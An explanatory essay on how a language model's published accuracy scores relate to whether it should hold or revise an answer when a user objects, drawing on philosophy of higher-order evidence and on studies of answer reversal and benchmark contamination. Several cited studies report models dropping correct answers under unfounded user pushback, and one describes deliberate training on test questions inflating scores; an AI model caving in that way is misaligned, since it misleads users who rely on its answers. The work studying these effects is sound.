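# Stale and Contaminated Accuracy Records of AI Models

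## What an accuracy record is and why a model might rely on one

An accuracy record is the measured share of questions in a specific set that a specific system answered correctly at a given time. Companies publish these records when they release a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text of its own, and outside researchers publish many more. People mostly use them to compare models, but a record could also matter when a user tells a model that it has made a mistake.

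Suppose an American woman asks a model whether she owes federal income tax on $30,000 that her father gave her towards a house. The model answers that she does not, because US law does not treat a gift as the recipient's income. She replies that this is wrong but gives no reason. This is pushback, a user's statement that the model's answer is wrong, with or without reasons. The model can keep its answer or give it up, and it has one other fact to consider, which is that its accuracy record in tax law is 90%.

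A 90% record corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). A 60% record corresponds to odds of only 1.5 to 1, so an objection given without reasons would deserve much more attention. A steadfastness policy is a rule for when a model keeps its answer despite a user's disagreement. One natural policy is to hold firm in subjects where the model's record is good and reconsider where it is poor, with the threshold set by what reconsidering tends to gain and lose.

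### Checkpoints, benchmarks and domains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights. Developers keep training, so one family of models has many checkpoints. Occasionally a company announces that a new model is replacing the current one, which is called a version update. A company may also change how a deployed system behaves without disclosing it, which is called a silent update. A snapshot name refers to one fixed system, but an alias can refer to different systems over time, just as "the Prime Minister" refers to different people in different years.

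A model's developer could write its accuracy record into the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or the model could have learned published scores from its training text. Any scores for tax law that it learned in training, however, are for other systems, most of them older. Nobody can test a checkpoint before it exists, and training it further on the result would produce a different checkpoint.

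An accuracy record usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key or another marking rule. A domain is a subject area, such as law or physics, with a single accuracy figure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compiled such a record for ten areas of law, including tax. They tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest scored 0.577. So 90% is a realistic figure for a strong model in law, at least on questions with four options.

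The woman with the gift asked her question without giving the model four answers to choose from. When questions required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness. That score is not the share of answers that were right, so it can't be compared directly with the multiple-choice score, but Manrique and colleagues also found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct; the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. Both formats ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). A multiple-choice score is therefore a decent way to pick the better of two models, but it is a poor measure of how often either is right, which a steadfastness policy depends on.

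The marking method can change the figure just as much. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reports how well models calculate US tax returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from that year, got 32% of returns right under strict marking and 52% when differences of a few dollars were allowed. When each line was marked separately, the same returns scored 81%, or 86% with the same allowance. A table could list any of these four figures as the model's "accuracy in tax".

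### Evidence about one's own reliability

A score of 90% bears on the model's answer only as evidence of the model's reliability, since it contains no information about fathers, gifts or the tax code. Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which is about the question itself, from higher-order evidence, which is about how reliable one's own judgment is. The latter term is now used more broadly, and Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, distinguishes four uses of it, including evidence about whether a belief is rational and evidence about what one's evidence supports. An accuracy record is higher-order evidence in the sense of evidence about reliability. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, describe a similar human case, in which a person feels sure that a favoured party will win an election and then sees data, perhaps a past track record, showing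 that they are strongly prone to wishful thinking about politics.

A stock example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, shows why accuracy records matter. A pilot works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where pilots are short of oxygen and get such sums right only half the time, while feeling clear-headed. Her gauges haven't changed and her arithmetic may be flawless, yet it seems reckless to fly on. The case is hard because she would feel clear-headed even if she had made a mistake, so she cannot find the fault by looking inward. Language models have a comparable problem with fluency. In the Colombian study, the relevance of written answers and their correctness tended to move in opposite directions (a rank correlation of −0.46), so sounding relevant is not a sign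 that an answer is correct.

Disagreement is another source of higher-order evidence, and most of the theory grew out of it. Two people are peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, asks what peers should do when they reach opposite conclusions. According to the Equal Weight View, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so if one thinks a claim is 80% likely and the other 20%, both should move to 50%.

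A user and a model are seldom peers in this sense. The model usually knows nothing of the user's reliability, and the two may not share their evidence. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives a version of the view that covers such cases. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, you should set aside your own reasoning on the question and be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, given what you have learned about the circumstances. If you expected to be right in 80% of such disagreements, you should be 80% confident that you are right in this one. The adviser may be better or worse than you, and the rating may differ by subject. The same friend can be your equal in arithmetic but less reliable than you on euthanasia.

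Elga's main argument for the view also implies that an accuracy record requires someone else to check the answers. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, assess a long series of horse races. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after enough races you could conclude, without ever learning the results, that you were much the better judge. Elga finds this absurd. By the same reasoning, a model could not build up a record in tax law by counting its disputes with users and crediting itself with most of them.

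Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*., draws the most direct link between a known error rate and a degree of confidence. Carmen solves a logic puzzle and is highly confident of her answer. She then learns that she has taken a drug, and she knows from long experience that she gets this sort of puzzle wrong 20% of the time under its influence. Christensen holds that she should now be about 80% confident. On what Christensen calls the Simple Thermometer Model, she treats her first answer as an instrument reading and asks how far to trust an instrument with that history. Under Roger White's Calibration Rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confidence in a conclusion should likewise equal one's prior expected reliability about it. Views on which confidence should match reliability are called calibrationism, and *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends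 a new version. Applied to the tax question, White's rule would put the model's confidence at about 90% before the user objects.

Christensen objects to dismissing a disagreement by using the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. A model would do this if it simply went over its reasoning again and argued that gifts are not income, that the user says this gift is, and that the user must therefore be mistaken. The model needs an assessment of its own reliability that does not depend on that reasoning. A score from a test that other people wrote and marked fits this description unusually well, which is the strongest argument for letting a model use one.

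Christensen cautions that a reliability assessment should not be a single number, since people, like thermometers, can be inaccurate in some conditions and accurate in others. Christensen also cautions that the method's results depend on the quality of its inputs. Dex, another of Christensen's characters, has the same bad history with the drug as Carmen but attributes it to repeated bad luck. Dex consults his estimate of his own reliability exactly as the method prescribes, stays extremely confident, and is still irrational. A language model that relied in good faith on an inflated score would be just as overconfident, though without Dex's arrogance.

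Kelly thinks the Equal Weight View leaves out too much. Suppose the shared evidence makes a claim unlikely. You see this and say 20%, but your peer misreads the evidence and says 80%. Under the view, you should both move to 50%, as if you had only the two opinions to go on. Kelly traces the problem to the difference between competence and performance. The view takes into account how good people generally are at judging evidence, but ignores how well they did this time. An accuracy record has the same limitation because it measures general competence, so the figure of 90% is just as high when the model is wrong.

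Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence. A mathematician who has found a genuine proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, but a proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubt does not cancel it. When a friend calculates each diner's share of a restaurant bill as $450, more than the whole bill, the friend's usual skill at arithmetic counts for practically nothing. Kelly sees no general answer to which kind of evidence counts for more. In the tax case, much would depend on whether the model can point to the provision that excludes gifts from income or is working from a half-remembered rule. If it can point to the provision, the record adds little. Christensen's later proposal, the Idealized Thermometer Model, also uses both kinds of evidence. One starts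 with the confidence that the first-order evidence really supports, then asks how good a guide that confidence would be in someone with, among other things, the agent's track record.

Some philosophers hold that higher-order evidence should not change first-order beliefs. On this view, the pilot should go on believing that she has enough fuel, and a model's record should not affect its tax answer, whether or not the record is accurate. This is hard to accept when the pilot is carrying passengers. On other views, errors in the record matter to different degrees. A calibrationist model whose record is ten points too high will be ten points too confident. On the Total Evidence View, good first-order evidence reduces the effect of the error, which is greatest when the model has little other evidence.

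Pushback can also be first-order evidence. Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement often is, in addition to being higher-order evidence. For example, the woman may know that the $30,000 was really her pay for a year's work in her father's shop. In that case it is income, and the model could not have learned this from any record of its accuracy in tax law.

### From a past score to a present answer

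All these views assume that somebody already has an estimate of reliability. Elga says that how to rate an adviser's competence is a huge and domain-specific question, and defers it. Kelly notes that track-record evidence is much easier to get in some domains than in others, and contrasts forecasting the weather with answering metaphysical questions. Tax law is mostly closer to weather forecasting. A statute settles whether a gift is income, though a court may take years to settle whether an elaborate scheme is lawful. A benchmark will tend to contain more of the settled questions.

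Even a good record is about the past, and using it now takes an inference. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, classes the testing of instruments and informants as second-order induction, the inductive assessment of practices that are themselves inductive. It is an everyday thing to do, though not a foolproof one: Huang, in *Track Records*, describes a computational model in which choosing whom to believe by track record can lower overall accuracy. Kelly's own example is a forecaster whose predictions of rain come true 80% of the time. We rely on her tomorrow because she cannot have seen tomorrow's weather in advance, because rain is easy to verify and there have been plenty of days to count, and because the person giving the forecast is still the same woman. With a language model each of these needs an argument. The step from "90% on the tax test" to "right about nine times in ten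 on tax questions today" rests on four premises:

1. The score equals the system's accuracy on questions it has not seen.
2. The marking is correct, and the test measures finely enough to separate the levels of accuracy that matter.
3. Accuracy carries over from the tested version to its successor.
4. The system that answers under a given name is the one that the testers tested.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, undermines the premise about unseen questions, because the model can then answer from memory. The premise about marking and fineness fails if the answer key contains mistakes, or if the test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top of its scale to be told apart. A small number of questions also makes a record imprecise. Only 22 of the Colombian multiple-choice questions were about tax. A model that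 got 20 of them right would have a record of 91%, but the standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions would run from about 72% to 97%. Carry-over becomes an issue whenever the model has been updated between the test and the conversation, and the premise about names is open to doubt wherever a company serves a system under an alias or updates it without announcing it.

The inference simplifies by taking the choice of domain as given. The question about the gift belongs to tax law, US federal tax law and the law of gifts, and a model's accuracy might differ in each. *TaxCalcBench* reports that models could calculate some of the simplest returns but reliably failed on the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complex rules on who qualifies. A single accuracy figure for tax averages over such differences, and it can do so even when all four premises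 hold.

A record can mislead because it was never right or because it has gone stale. A score inflated by contamination or based on a faulty answer key was wrong on the day of the test. Running the same questions on the same checkpoint again will reproduce the error, so correcting it requires new questions or a better key. A stale record was right when measured but no longer describes the deployed system. The old test may still be good, in which case running it on the current system is enough. Some records have both faults, such as an inflated score that customers still quote two versions later.

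Errors in a record can also understate a model's accuracy. Contamination usually raises a score, but a faulty answer key can lower it. If 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95. A stale record can be too low or too high. Suppose a model's predecessor scored 80% in tax law and the model itself would score 92%. If it relies on the old figure, it will put its odds of being right at 4 to 1 when they are 11.5 to 1, and will give up correct answers too easily. If instead the record is 90% and the true figure is 75%, the model will put its odds at 9 to 1 when they are 3 to 1, and will defend wrong answers against users who were right to object.

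## How an accuracy figure decides whether to hold or yield

Suppose for now that the record is correct and the model answers 90% of tax questions like the woman's correctly. How it should use that figure depends on what she tells it. If she gives a different answer, the model can weigh her reliability against its own. If she only asks "Are you sure?", the model should consider whether rechecking tends to correct more wrong answers than it introduces. Each case has a simple rule, but applying either rule requires at least one number that an accuracy record does not contain.

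### When the user gives a different answer

The woman either owes income tax on the gift or she doesn't. The model's answer is no and hers is yes, so exactly one of them is right. Suppose users like her get 70% of such questions right, and their errors are independent of the model's, so they are just as accurate on the questions the model gets wrong.

Out of 100 questions, the model gets 90 right, and users get 27 of those wrong. The model gets the other 10 wrong, and users get 7 of those right. They therefore disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 27 of them, or 79%. In general, if the model's accuracy is *a* and the user's is *u*, the odds that the model is right when they disagree are

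a(1 − u) / [(1 − a)u] = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [u / (1 − u)]

When a user disagrees with the model, the odds that the model is right are its usual odds of being right divided by the user's. For a model that is 90% accurate and a user who is 70% accurate, that is 9 ÷ 2.33, or about 3.9 to 1. If the model's accuracy were 65%, the odds would be 1.86 ÷ 2.33, or 0.8 to 1, a 44% chance of being right, and the same objection should then change its answer. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the model should side with whoever is more accurate.

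Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) considers what follows from treating people, oneself included, as instruments. On this view, it seems I can't reasonably trust my own convictions over yours unless I had reason beforehand to expect to be right more often. An accuracy record could give a model that reason, but only alongside an estimate of the user's accuracy. That estimate is hard to make from the text alone, since a tax accountant and someone who partly remembers a podcast may type the same words. The difficulty matters less when the model's recorded accuracy is high. At 90%, the model should hold its answer against anyone who is right less than 90% of the time.

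*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a similar rule in philosophy: when you learn how confident someone else is in a claim, you multiply your odds on it by theirs. A user who is 70% confident that the model is wrong gives its answer odds of 3 to 7, and 9 × 3/7 is again about 3.9. Multiplying makes sense only if each opinion brings separate evidence. Two people who know that a die is fair will each put the odds against a six at 5 to 1, and they would be silly to conclude that the odds are 25 to 1.

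Users and models often share their evidence, since both may have learned their tax law from the same mistaken website. On a two-answer question, the rule still works when errors are shared, because two parties who are both wrong give the same answer and have no dispute. The more accurate party is right in most disputes however much the errors overlap. In the example, users are wrong on 30 questions and the model on 10. If they are wrong together on 8 questions, instead of the 3 that independence implies, the model is right in 22 of 24 disputes, or 92%. If they are never wrong together, it is right in 30 of 40, or 75%.

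Selective pushback is a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that users speak up whenever they disagree, and many people keep quiet unless they are sure. Suppose that users voice all 7 of their justified disagreements but only 9 of the 27 mistaken ones. The model is then right in 9 of 16 disputes, or 56%, although nobody's accuracy has changed. In general, the odds that the model is right in a dispute are its overall odds of being right, multiplied by the chance that a user objects to a right answer and divided by the chance that a user objects to a wrong one.

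If users object to everything, that ratio is 1 and the objection should change nothing. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested this kind of case on six older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, and a scripted user then contradicted every judgment. The models reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their judgments, and reversals from right to wrong outnumbered those from wrong to right by about three to one. Jittham reports an average accuracy loss of 6.3 percentage points, but the reported reversals imply about 13, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

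With more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong. Suppose the woman asks which of four forms her father should file, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong forms. The model and the user are both wrong on 3 questions in 100, and choose different forms on 2 of those. In total, they disagree on 36 questions in 100. The model is right in 75% of these disputes, the user in 19%, and neither in 6%. If the model's accuracy is 65%, the shares are 38%, 48% and 14%. So the model can have good reason to drop its answer in a dispute without having equally good reason to adopt the user's.

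### When the user only objects

A bare "that's wrong" on a yes-or-no question logically implies the other answer, and if the woman has worked out an answer herself, the odds rule still applies. Often she will only have a doubt, and models respond quite differently to a doubt than to a rival opinion. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven commercial models 240 short moral scenarios, each with the model's own earlier answer and one line from a user, and compared the results with the same exchanges without that line. A contrary opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge moved them by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten of the models, rankings by susceptibility to opinions and by susceptibility to challenges were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01), though they became more alike when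 the models had to answer yes or no. Moral scenarios have no agreed answer key, so these figures measure how much the verdicts changed but not whether they improved.

Where there is a key, the effect of a challenge depends on how many answers the model spoils and how many it repairs. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of right answers that it abandons after pushback, and the correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines them with the accuracy before pushback, *a*. A share *a* of the answers was right and the model spoils *k* of those, while a share 1 − *a* was wrong and the model repairs *c* of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

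(1 − a)c − ak

The net gain in right answers from reconsidering is zero when *a* equals c/(c + k), the break-even accuracy. Reconsidering gains more right answers than it loses below that accuracy and loses more than it gains above it, so the model should keep its first answer when its odds of being right exceed c/k.

Lee measured both rates in four small open models, three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model chose one of four options. The user then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply of at most 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before choosing again. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the change in percentage points and its 95% interval. The break-even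 column is calculated from the two rates.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 59.4 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | 76.1 | +5.7 (+2.9 to +8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | 77.4 | +3.8 (+0.9 to +6.8) |
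| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 93.2 | +3.9 (+2.1 to +5.9) |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 74.2 | −1.2 (−4.8 to +2.4) |

Qwen3-4B answered 85.9% of the science questions correctly but still gained from being challenged, because its break-even accuracy was 93.2%. OLMo-2 was less accurate, at 76.6%, but this was above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and it lost 1.2 points under pushback. The interval around that loss includes zero, so the true effect could easily be a small gain. Someone relying on accuracy alone would have had the stronger model hold firm and the weaker one reconsider, which is the wrong policy for both.

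Reply length mattered at least as much as the choice of model. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and it repaired 12.3% of its wrong MMLU answers. With 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43.2%. Its cave rate rose much less, so the break-even accuracy went from below the model's actual accuracy to well above it. A company would conclude that this model should ignore pushback on MMLU questions if it tested short replies, but yield to it if it tested long ones.

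Lee writes that the break-even rule accounts for OLMo-2's loss. This is true by arithmetic, because the formula always holds on the questions used to measure its two rates. Reitich (2026) derives the same formula in *Correction and Corruption* and makes this point, adding that the rates are specific to a task, prompt and set of inputs rather than to a model. The rule becomes a prediction only when someone applies old rates to new questions. Reitich tried this with arithmetic problems and a different kind of second look, in which one model saw another's worked solution. Predictions from rates pooled over all difficulty levels missed the accuracy at a single level by 7.1 percentage points on average. Using separate rates for each level reduced the average error to 3.8 points.

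Lee's figures show how a threshold measured in one domain could be wrong for another. Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy was 76.1% on MMLU. Anyone who applied that threshold to school science, where the model scores 85.9%, would tell it to hold firm and would lose the 3.9 points it gains there by reconsidering. A steadfastness policy needs a cave rate and a correction rate for each domain, as well as an accuracy record.

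If the user keeps challenging the model and the two rates stay the same from round to round, each challenge shrinks the gap between the model's accuracy and the break-even figure by the same proportion. Qwen3-4B would climb towards 93.2% on the science questions, and OLMo-2 would sink towards 74.2%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell towards a limit in this way on school maths problems when it was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?". In practice the rates probably change, since a model that has already checked an answer twice may find little new on the third attempt.

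### Rates in other models

Lee's models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five of Google's Gemini models, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. After mistaken criticism, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed 70.2% of its right answers, 3.8 Flash reversed 20.0%, and 4.0 Argon, the strongest, reversed 7.5%. Bui also had the models judge whether pieces of code met their requirements, then sent a complaint that named no fault. The models' confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. They were reacting to the complaint without telling good code from bad, which severely limits how much they can repair.

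Models abandon right answers more often when the user supplies an argument. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a written argument for a wrong option after they had chosen the right one. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers, and the other models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3%. The average ranged from 20.9% to 80.8% depending on the subject. These figures don't measure whether models accept valid corrections, because every argument was for a wrong answer. An argument is also first-order evidence, which neither rule covers, so the model should judge it on its merits.

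Huang and Zhang found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was mildly challenged on arithmetic problems, it recalculated and abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 often announced a new answer without showing any work, and when the user asserted the opposite, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models come from Anthropic, so even models from the same company may need separate measurements.

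A model can lose accuracy by revising its answers even when its correction rate is much higher than its cave rate. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their own answers, with no user involved. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than any of Lee's, began with 89% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about short texts. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122. Its break-even accuracy was about 87%.

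When a model is challenged, equal rates of caving (dropping a right answer) and correction (fixing a wrong one) leave its accuracy unchanged only if it was right half the time. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged eight open models on trivia questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had a cave rate five times its correction rate, while the two rates were nearly equal in the version with 7 billion weights (18.3% and 19.4%). Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model of that size to double-check is roughly neutral. But this model got about 60% of the questions right, so at those rates it would lose more right answers than it gained. The correction rates are also uncertain, because the experiment kept only answers that a first automatic check had marked as right. Its "wrong" answers were the few that a second check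 then rejected, and these are an unusual sample of mistakes.

Lee's high correction rates may also be partly due to the multiple-choice format, where a model that gives up a wrong option has only three others to choose from. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used questions with short written answers, and found that an empty challenge unsettled right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Tran followed 81 mistakes that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, while telling the model the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. If a model doesn't know who painted a picture, challenging its answer won't supply the name. The woman's tax question is probably somewhere in between, since a model that half-remembers a rule may or may not recover it by reasoning.

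Lee's scripted user also challenged every answer, right or wrong. Real users presumably object more often to wrong answers, which makes reconsidering more worthwhile, because the formula should use the model's accuracy on the answers that users challenge. OLMo-2 is so close to break-even on the science questions that its loss would disappear if users were just 14% more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one and the two rates stayed the same.

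### Small differences near 100%

Both rules express accuracy as odds, which grow very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%. An accuracy of 60% gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and 65% gives about 1.9 to 1, so five points make little difference. But 93% gives about 13 to 1, and 98% gives 49 to 1. Here five points nearly quadruple the odds because they cut the share of wrong answers from 7% to 2%.

Suppose a model and a user who is right 90% of the time disagree on a two-answer question. Under the odds rule, the model has an 84% chance of being right if its accuracy is 98%, but only a 60% chance if its accuracy is 93%. At 98%, the model can hold its answer with some confidence. At 93%, it should tell the user that the matter is close.

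The accuracy figure matters just as much when a model faces a bare challenge. Reitich notes that for a second look to break even, the correction rate must be three times the cave rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. Even if it corrected every mistake, a model with 95% accuracy would lose by reconsidering if it abandoned more than about 5% of its right answers. Reitich cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems. It began with 191 right, so it could gain nine at most, and it ended with 183.

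Suppose a model abandons 2% of its right answers when challenged, which is lower than any cave rate in the table above. If its accuracy is 98%, reconsidering improves its results only if it corrects more than 98% of its mistakes, which is hardly realistic. At 93% accuracy, it needs to correct only about 27% of them.

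## Test questions seen in training

The calculations so far have treated a model's accuracy as known, but the figure comes from a test. Developers train language models on so much of the web that the training data often contains some of the test's questions. A model can then score 90% by answering some questions from memory, and get noticeably fewer than 90% of new questions right.

### How test questions get into training data

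The simplest form of contamination is a word-for-word copy. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large collections of text and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. One MMLU question asked what happens when a company lets customers pay after 60 days instead of 30. A web page contained the question and its four options in the same order, followed by the answer. Such copies can predate the benchmark, because the people who compile a test may take questions from websites. In other cases, an online quiz borrows a question from a test, or a blog post or research paper quotes one as an example.

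A paraphrase or translation of a test question can reveal the answer as well as an exact copy can, but it is harder to find because the words differ. A discussion of the solution can reveal the answer without containing the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) mentions blog posts, teaching materials and written-out solutions as sources, along with the collections of sample questions and answers that developers use late in training.

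A developer could also train on a test deliberately. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored about 96% on MMLU after such training. The best model on the public leaderboard HELM Lite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%.

### The size of the error

Let *q* be the share of test questions that the model has seen, *m* its accuracy on those, and *a* its accuracy on the rest. Its score *s* is a mixture of the two accuracies:

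s = (1 − q)a + qm

Someone who knows the score and wants the accuracy on unseen questions can turn this round:

a = (s − qm) / (1 − q)

Suppose that a model scores 90% on MMLU and that its training text included 27.7% of the questions, the share that Xu and colleagues found in one large collection of training text. Suppose also that it gets 98% of those questions right, a figure that is purely an assumption. Its accuracy on the other questions is then (0.90 − 0.277 × 0.98) / 0.723, or about 87%, so its odds of being right on a new question are about 6.7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If a user who is right 88% of the time disagrees with the model on a yes-or-no question, the model should defer to the user, although its 90% score implies that it should keep its answer.

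The result depends heavily on *m*. If *m* is also 0.90, having seen the questions made no difference and the score is accurate. If *m* is 1, all ten mistakes in every 100 questions fall among the 72 or so that the model had not seen, and *a* is 0.86. That is the lowest *a* can be, so with this share of seen questions, contamination can have added at most about four points to a score of 90%. The possible error is larger at lower scores. With the same share of seen questions, a model that scores 60% could have an accuracy of only 45% on the unseen ones.

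The formula also treats the seen questions as no easier than the others, which may be wrong. Textbooks and websites repeat the basics, so the questions that appear most often online may be the easy ones. A model would then do better on them even if it had never seen them, and the formula would count the whole difference as an effect of contamination.

Users' questions can also appear in the training data. Many web pages explain whether people owe tax on gifts, so the model was probably trained on the answer to the woman's question many times. If users' questions were as common in the training data as the test's, a contaminated score of 90% would describe the model's accuracy for users quite well. The score is misleading when the test questions are more common there than users' questions, which is likely when the test is famous and a user asks about an unusual family arrangement.

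### Counting overlaps

To estimate *q*, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and flagged the question if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in a collection of text. Of 1,000 sampled MMLU questions, the search flagged 27.7% in DCLM-baseline, a public training collection with text up to 2022, and 13.2% in the Pile, an older and smaller one. The shares were 13.5% and 9.0% in two web crawls from early 2025. DCLM-baseline and the Pile differed more on ARC-Challenge, the school science test from the previous section, at 32.6% and 1.4%. The value of *q* therefore depends on what a developer trained on, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish.

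Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the questions flagged in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format, 2.1% appeared with the answer in ordinary prose, and 10.9% appeared alone. If the same proportions hold for MMLU and only questions that appeared with answers count, *q* falls to about 23.5%, and the accuracy in the example above rises from 86.9% to 87.5%.

These counts are evidence of exposure, but they don't show that scores are inflated. A developer may not have used that collection or may have filtered the questions out, and a model may have been trained on a question without retaining anything useful. The counts can also be too low, because the search finds only exact matches. It flagged one of 500 problems from SWE-bench, a programming test, in each of the 2025 crawls, and none in the older collections. Yet an audit described below found that several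 leading models can reproduce solutions to some of the test's problems from memory.

Overlap could affect the cave rate as well as the accuracy. Lee measured the rates in the previous section on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two of the tests with the most overlap. A model may be less likely to abandon a right answer it has memorised than one it has worked out, in which case it would abandon more right answers on new questions than it did on these tests. This is speculation, but it is a reason to measure the cave rate on new questions too.

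### What exposure does to a score

Measuring the effect of seeing test questions in training requires comparing models that saw them with models that did not. Singh (2026) did this in *LeakScale* with 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task offered four values to choose from, and the right one was arbitrary, so a model could beat chance only if its training had included the answer. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Without training on the answer, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. With it, they were right 28% to 36% of the time, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

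These gains are modest for models trained on every answer dozens of times, and *m* in the formula never rose above 0.36. However, Singh ran the adapters at well below full strength, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to commercial models. The differences between models are more informative. Google's Gemma 4 31B gained more on database queries (10.7 points) than on Python code (4.3), while Mistral 7B, a smaller French model, gained more on Python (7.2) than on database queries (3.2), so no standard correction would suit both. Rewording the tasks left the gains almost unchanged, and when Singh also restructured the database or the code interface, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained.

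Unlike Singh's tasks, real benchmarks include some questions that a model can solve without having seen them. For *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to reason step by step, with and without worked answers to half of the questions from six maths and science tests. Including the test questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%, and its score on each test by between 6.5 and 11.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose by 7.4 points.

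Wang and colleagues also took four models that could already reason well and gave them a final round of training on the test questions. The models' average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. This comparison is weaker because no matching group of models received the same amount of extra training on other questions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself.

If a model's accuracy on new questions is 80% and contamination adds 8.8 points to its record, the odds of a correct answer will appear to be nearly 8 to 1 when they are really 4 to 1. The experiments used small models and heavy exposure to test questions, though, so the gain should be smaller for a large developer that tries to keep tests out of its data.

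### Detecting contamination

Outsiders can seldom search a company's training data, so researchers look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. Most methods assume that a model will be more confident about text it has seen, or repeat it more exactly. Wang and colleagues tried ten methods, measuring how often each ranked a seen question above an unseen one. Guessing would score 50%. On the newly contaminated Qwen model, the best method averaged 89% over the six tests, but it needed a comparison model with similar training. Several simpler methods scored about 75%.

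After a later stage of training that developers commonly use, the contamination became harder to detect. The best detection method fell to 80% and the simpler ones to about 61%, but the model still scored five points higher than an uncontaminated one that had gone through the same stage. For the four models that could already reason, the methods averaged between 46% and 66%.

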